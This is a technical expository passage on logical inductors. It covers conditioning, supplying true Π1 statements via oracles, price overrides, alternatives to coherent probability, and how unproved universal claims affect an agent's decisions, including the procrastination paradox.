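A designer can also leave the market as it is and read off conditional prices. On day n, the price of φ given ψ is the ratio P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), but Garrabrant and colleagues set it to 1 if the ratio is above 1 or the price of ψ is 0. The cap is necessary because prices on a given day need not be coherent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

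"Logical Induction" proves that if P is a logical inductor over a theory, its probabilities conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over that theory with ψ as an extra axiom. A designer can also add any efficiently computable sequence of axioms by conditioning on one more of them each day.

This is plausible for a single axiom ψ because a trader that could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the original market by copying each bet there. Let q be the price of φ given ψ on some day. Instead of buying φ at q, the trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell q shares of ψ in the original market. The sale pays for the purchase. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − q when φ is true and loses q when φ is false, exactly as if it had bought φ at q. If PA does not refute ψ, non-dogmatism eventually keeps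 ψ's price away from 0, so dividing by that price causes no lasting problem.

As an invented example, suppose the limiting prices of Con(PA) and Con(PA_1) are 80 and 60 cents.

| Which theories are consistent | Limiting price | Given Con(PA) | Given "PA is inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both PA and PA_1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| PA but not PA_1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

Conditioning on Con(PA) raises the price of Con(PA_1) from 60 to 75 cents but leaves it uncertain. Unlike adding an axiom, conditioning keeps the original prices available, so the designer can stop conditioning on a statement that turns out to be false.

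Conditioning works only on sentences with positive probability, and some designs assign probability zero to sentences a designer may want to condition on. Paul Christiano developed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, and the plan was to strengthen it by repeatedly conditioning on a principle about how accurately it describes itself. The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the logic must assign probability zero to this principle and its own coherence both being true. Non-dogmatism ensures that a logical inductor assigns positive probability to any single axiom consistent with PA, and uniform non-dogmatism ensures the same for any consistent list of axioms that a program can produce.

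### Supplying the true Π1 statements

A designer with a halting oracle could have the deductive process go through all Π1 statements, use the oracle to check whether a search for a counterexample would ever halt, and release each statement whose search would not. This fails Garrabrant and colleagues' requirement that a program be able to list the axioms, because no program can list the true Π1 statements. But they mention that a market could take in one random bit each day, and it could take in the oracle's answers in the same way.

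Every true Π1 statement now has a limiting price of 1, and the enlarged theory also refutes every false Π2 statement. If "for every x there is a y such that θ(x,y)" is false, some number x has no matching y, and the oracle supplies the true Π1 statement "no y matches this x". For example, if the Collatz conjecture fails because some sequence grows for ever, the conjecture's price now tends to 0, whether or not PA alone could refute it. The prices of Π2 statements now behave as those of Π1 statements did before. They tend to 0 for false statements, and to 1 for true statements only if the theory proves them.

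Goodstein's theorem is one of the true Π2 statements that remain open. Suppose PA could prove it from finitely many true Π1 statements, which we can combine into a single statement φ. For each starting number, a program could then search for either the end of the Goodstein sequence or a counterexample to φ, and PA alone could prove that this program always halts. Since φ has no counterexample, the program always finds the end of the sequence. But Goodstein sequences last so long that no program that PA proves to halt on every input can compute their lengths. So PA cannot prove the theorem even using the oracle, and the theorem's limiting price stays strictly between 0 and 1.

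An oracle for the next level would settle these statements but leave some three-quantifier statements undecided. Even the first step makes the inductor uncomputable. No program can even produce approximations that converge to the new limiting prices, because no limit-computable coherent assignment is certain of every true Π1 statement.

### Replacing prices with the result of a search

A designer who wants to keep the algorithm computable can run a logical inductor and replace its prices for Π1 statements with those from believing until refuted, which are 1 − 1/(n+2) on day n unless a counterexample has turned up. The price of Con(PA) then tends to 1. If the inductor still prices the negation at 30 cents, the two prices add up to $1.30 in the limit, but the designer can fix this by replacing the prices of negations as well.

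Other sentences are harder to fix. One example is "for every x there is a y such that y = x and no proof of a contradiction from PA has y or fewer symbols". PA proves that this is equivalent to Con(PA), but it has an extra quantifier, so a program that recognises Π1 statements by their form would leave it at the inductor's price, which tends to 70 cents. From day 99 onwards, the override prices Con(PA) above 99 cents, so a trader can sell Con(PA), buy the other sentence and gain about 29 cents a day.

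This loss is more serious than the one that believing until refuted causes by itself, which occurs only in worlds where PA is inconsistent. Once the equivalence is in the deductive process, the two shares have the same value in every plausible world, so the new trader gains in all of them.

The designer could search for sentences provably equivalent to Con(PA) and override their prices too. But suppose the inductor's limiting price for the twin prime conjecture is 80 cents. Its limiting price for "PA is consistent and the twin prime conjecture is true" is at most 70 cents, because that sentence implies Con(PA), whose limiting price is 70 cents. If the designer sets the price of Con(PA) to $1, coherence requires the other two prices to be equal, so at least one of them has to change.

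A more thorough repair would condition the inductor each day on a growing list of Π1 statements for which the search has found no counterexample. Some false statements have very late counterexamples, so new false statements can keep entering the list and distorting other prices until the search removes them. By the impossibility result, no repair of this kind can make every price converge to a coherent limit while the prices of true Π1 statements go to 1. The designer could instead leave the prices alone and report the search separately, but anyone using both would have two different answers about Con(PA).

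### Dealing only in claims that someone checks

One could avoid the problem by never betting on a claim that might remain unsettled. *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* examines what betting arguments can justify if a bet on an undecidable sentence may never pay out. They no longer support the full laws of probability. For mutually exclusive sentences φ and ψ, they support only sub-additivity:

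P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ).

Con(PA) and its negation could then both cost $0, while "PA is either consistent or inconsistent" costs $1. Under the ordinary rules, a trader would buy the two free shares and sell the $1 share. Under the changed rules, a trader who did this would owe $1 on the disjunction and might never collect on either share they bought.

The post also discusses an argument for keeping additivity and adopting intuitionistic logic, in which "φ or not φ" is not automatically true. That argument assumes agents who already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, which is the assumption that logical induction was meant to remove. Both approaches remove the betting argument for requiring coherent probabilities, but still allow an agent to have them.

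Another design replaces prices with rewards. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out every logical fact relevant to a decision. Roughly, such an agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high reward come true. A hypothesis might combine a recommendation to run a certain program with a predicted reward for each run. The agent can compare that prediction with the reward it receives, without judging whether the program will always behave well.

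With this approach, the designer gives up any answer to the universal question. It also relies on repeated trials, so it is better suited to decisions with quick feedback than to a single irreversible choice. If a bad hypothesis predicts a high reward, the agent may have to act on it to find out that the prediction is false.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) keeps probabilities but assigns them to future observations. An incomplete model restricts some features of the observations and assigns no probabilities to the possibilities it leaves open. For example, a model might require every even-numbered raven to be black and place no restriction on the odd-numbered ones. Kosoy's method associates each model in a collection with gamblers whose bets are sure to profit if the model is correct. The method chooses forecasts that keep these gamblers from winning without limit, so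 the forecasts come to agree with every correct model in the collection.

The forecasts can therefore learn that the next even-numbered raven will be black, even if no rule predicts the odd-numbered ones. But the method treats "every even-numbered raven is black" as a model and does not assign a probability to that model being true. This is a loss for mathematicians, who often use universal statements as premises in proofs and cannot learn from either design how likely those premises are. It does not affect someone who only bets on particular ravens.

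### What the gap means for an agent

Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor over PA to decide whether to run a program. The program never does harm, but PA cannot prove this. As with programs that never halt, the agent becomes nearly sure that the program is safe up to any computable horizon f(n), but it might remain 40% confident that the program will eventually do harm.

Whether this affects the decision depends on how the agent values late events. Suppose running the program gains 1 unit and harm loses 10 units, no matter how late it occurs. If the agent assigns harm a 40% probability, the expected loss is 4 units, so the agent refuses to run the program even though it is harmless.

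Now suppose that harm matters half as much with each further step. Let T be the step at which the program first does harm, and let X = 2^(−T), or 0 if it never does. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor's expected value on day n for a quantity between 0 and 1 as

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + ... + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)].

The first price in the brackets is for "the program does harm at some time", and it tends to 40 cents. It contributes about 0.40/n to the average, or 0.0004 on day 1,000. The other prices are for harm within the first log₂ n steps, which PA rules out, so they tend to 0. The expected value of X therefore tends to 0, and the agent eventually runs the program.

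The 40% is the probability assigned to models where the harm occurs at a nonstandard step. In those models, X is smaller than 1/k for every ordinary number k, and the definition of expected value treats it as 0.

Discounting also has a drawback, which is that the same agent would hardly care about a program that does serious harm after 2^1,000 steps. In the discussion under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant questions discounting by asking whether a wonderful civilization that lasts for t steps and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who answers "no" for every t cannot discount the future in this way.

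An agent that can stop the program has an easier decision. On day n, it only needs to decide whether to let the program run for the next f(n) steps, and the prices for these limited periods tend to 1. The universal statement matters most when the agent must make one permanent decision and does not discount late harm.

### The procrastination problem

An agent can also go wrong by relying on something good to happen "at some time". In one example, each agent in an endless line wants somebody to press a button. Agent 0 can press it or leave it to agent 1, who can leave it to agent 2, and so on. If each agent trusts that a later one will press the button, nobody ever does. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems about agents that must trust their future selves, reports that Christiano's probabilistic logic suffers from a probabilistic version of this paradox.

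*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* analyzes a similar case using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that may consult it. Let A_i mean that agent i presses the button, and let B_i mean that agent i or a later agent does. Agent i must press if the probability of B_(i+1) is below 1, and otherwise may do anything.

Suppose the probability of B_i were below 1 for some i. B_(i+1) implies B_i, so the probability of B_(i+1) would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make the probability of B_i equal to 1, a contradiction. So every B_i has probability 1. But no agent then has to press, and every A_i can have probability 0. The oracle can therefore consistently be certain that some agent presses the button and also certain, for each agent, that this agent does not.

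If each agent's action is the result of a finite computation, non-dogmatism rules out this combination in the limiting prices of a logical inductor over PA. Suppose no agent ever presses the button. PA can prove this for each agent separately, so the limiting price of each A_i is 0. "Some agent presses the button" is false, and PA proves only truths, so PA does not prove it. By non-dogmatism, its limiting price is some number c below 1.

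We can also show that if agents use the inductor's prices, at least one of them eventually presses the button. Suppose agent n waits only if, on day n, the price of "some agent after n presses the button" is exactly $1. If nobody ever pressed, these sentences would all have the same limiting price c, since PA proves that none of the first n agents presses. By affine coherence, the price of the nth sentence on day n would also tend to c. It would eventually fall below $1, so an agent would press the button, contradicting the assumption that nobody does.

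This protection is weak. If each agent waits whenever the price is at least 99 cents, the argument shows only that c would have to be at least 0.99 for nobody to press, which non-dogmatism allows.

The protection also depends on the axioms being true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, so a logical inductor over PA can condition on the new axiom. The result is a logical inductor over the enlarged theory, by the theorem on conditionals. Suppose agent i presses the button exactly when i encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA. The enlarged theory proves that some agent presses, so the limiting price of that claim is 1. But PA proves of each agent that it does not press, so the limiting price of each A_i is 0. Non-dogmatism does not help, because "some agent presses the button" is now a theorem. Anyone who relied on these prices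 could wait forever for one of these agents to press the button.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses the same theory to show that consistency is too weak a requirement in a related setting. It extends a theory with a predicate for the sentences a reasoner may assert. If the original theory is PA with "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory is consistent but proves that "0 = 1" is assertible.

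False theories of this kind can also arise when agents trust their successors too fully. Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories, each of which extends PA and proves that the next is sound, meaning that whatever the next theory proves is true. These theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. A commenter on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* pointed out that the proof also requires the series to be definable in arithmetic. The same discussion includes a safer alternative, an infinite series of sound theories that each prove only the next one's consistency.

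A designer can't detect the false axiom by testing prices on individual cases. The enlarged theory is consistent and contains PA, so it agrees with PA on every question PA settles. Adding a deadline to the claim avoids the problem under both theories. For any computable f, PA can settle whether some agent presses the button by step f(n). If no agent ever does, the price of this claim on day n tends to 0, even for the inductor that is certain some agent will eventually press it.
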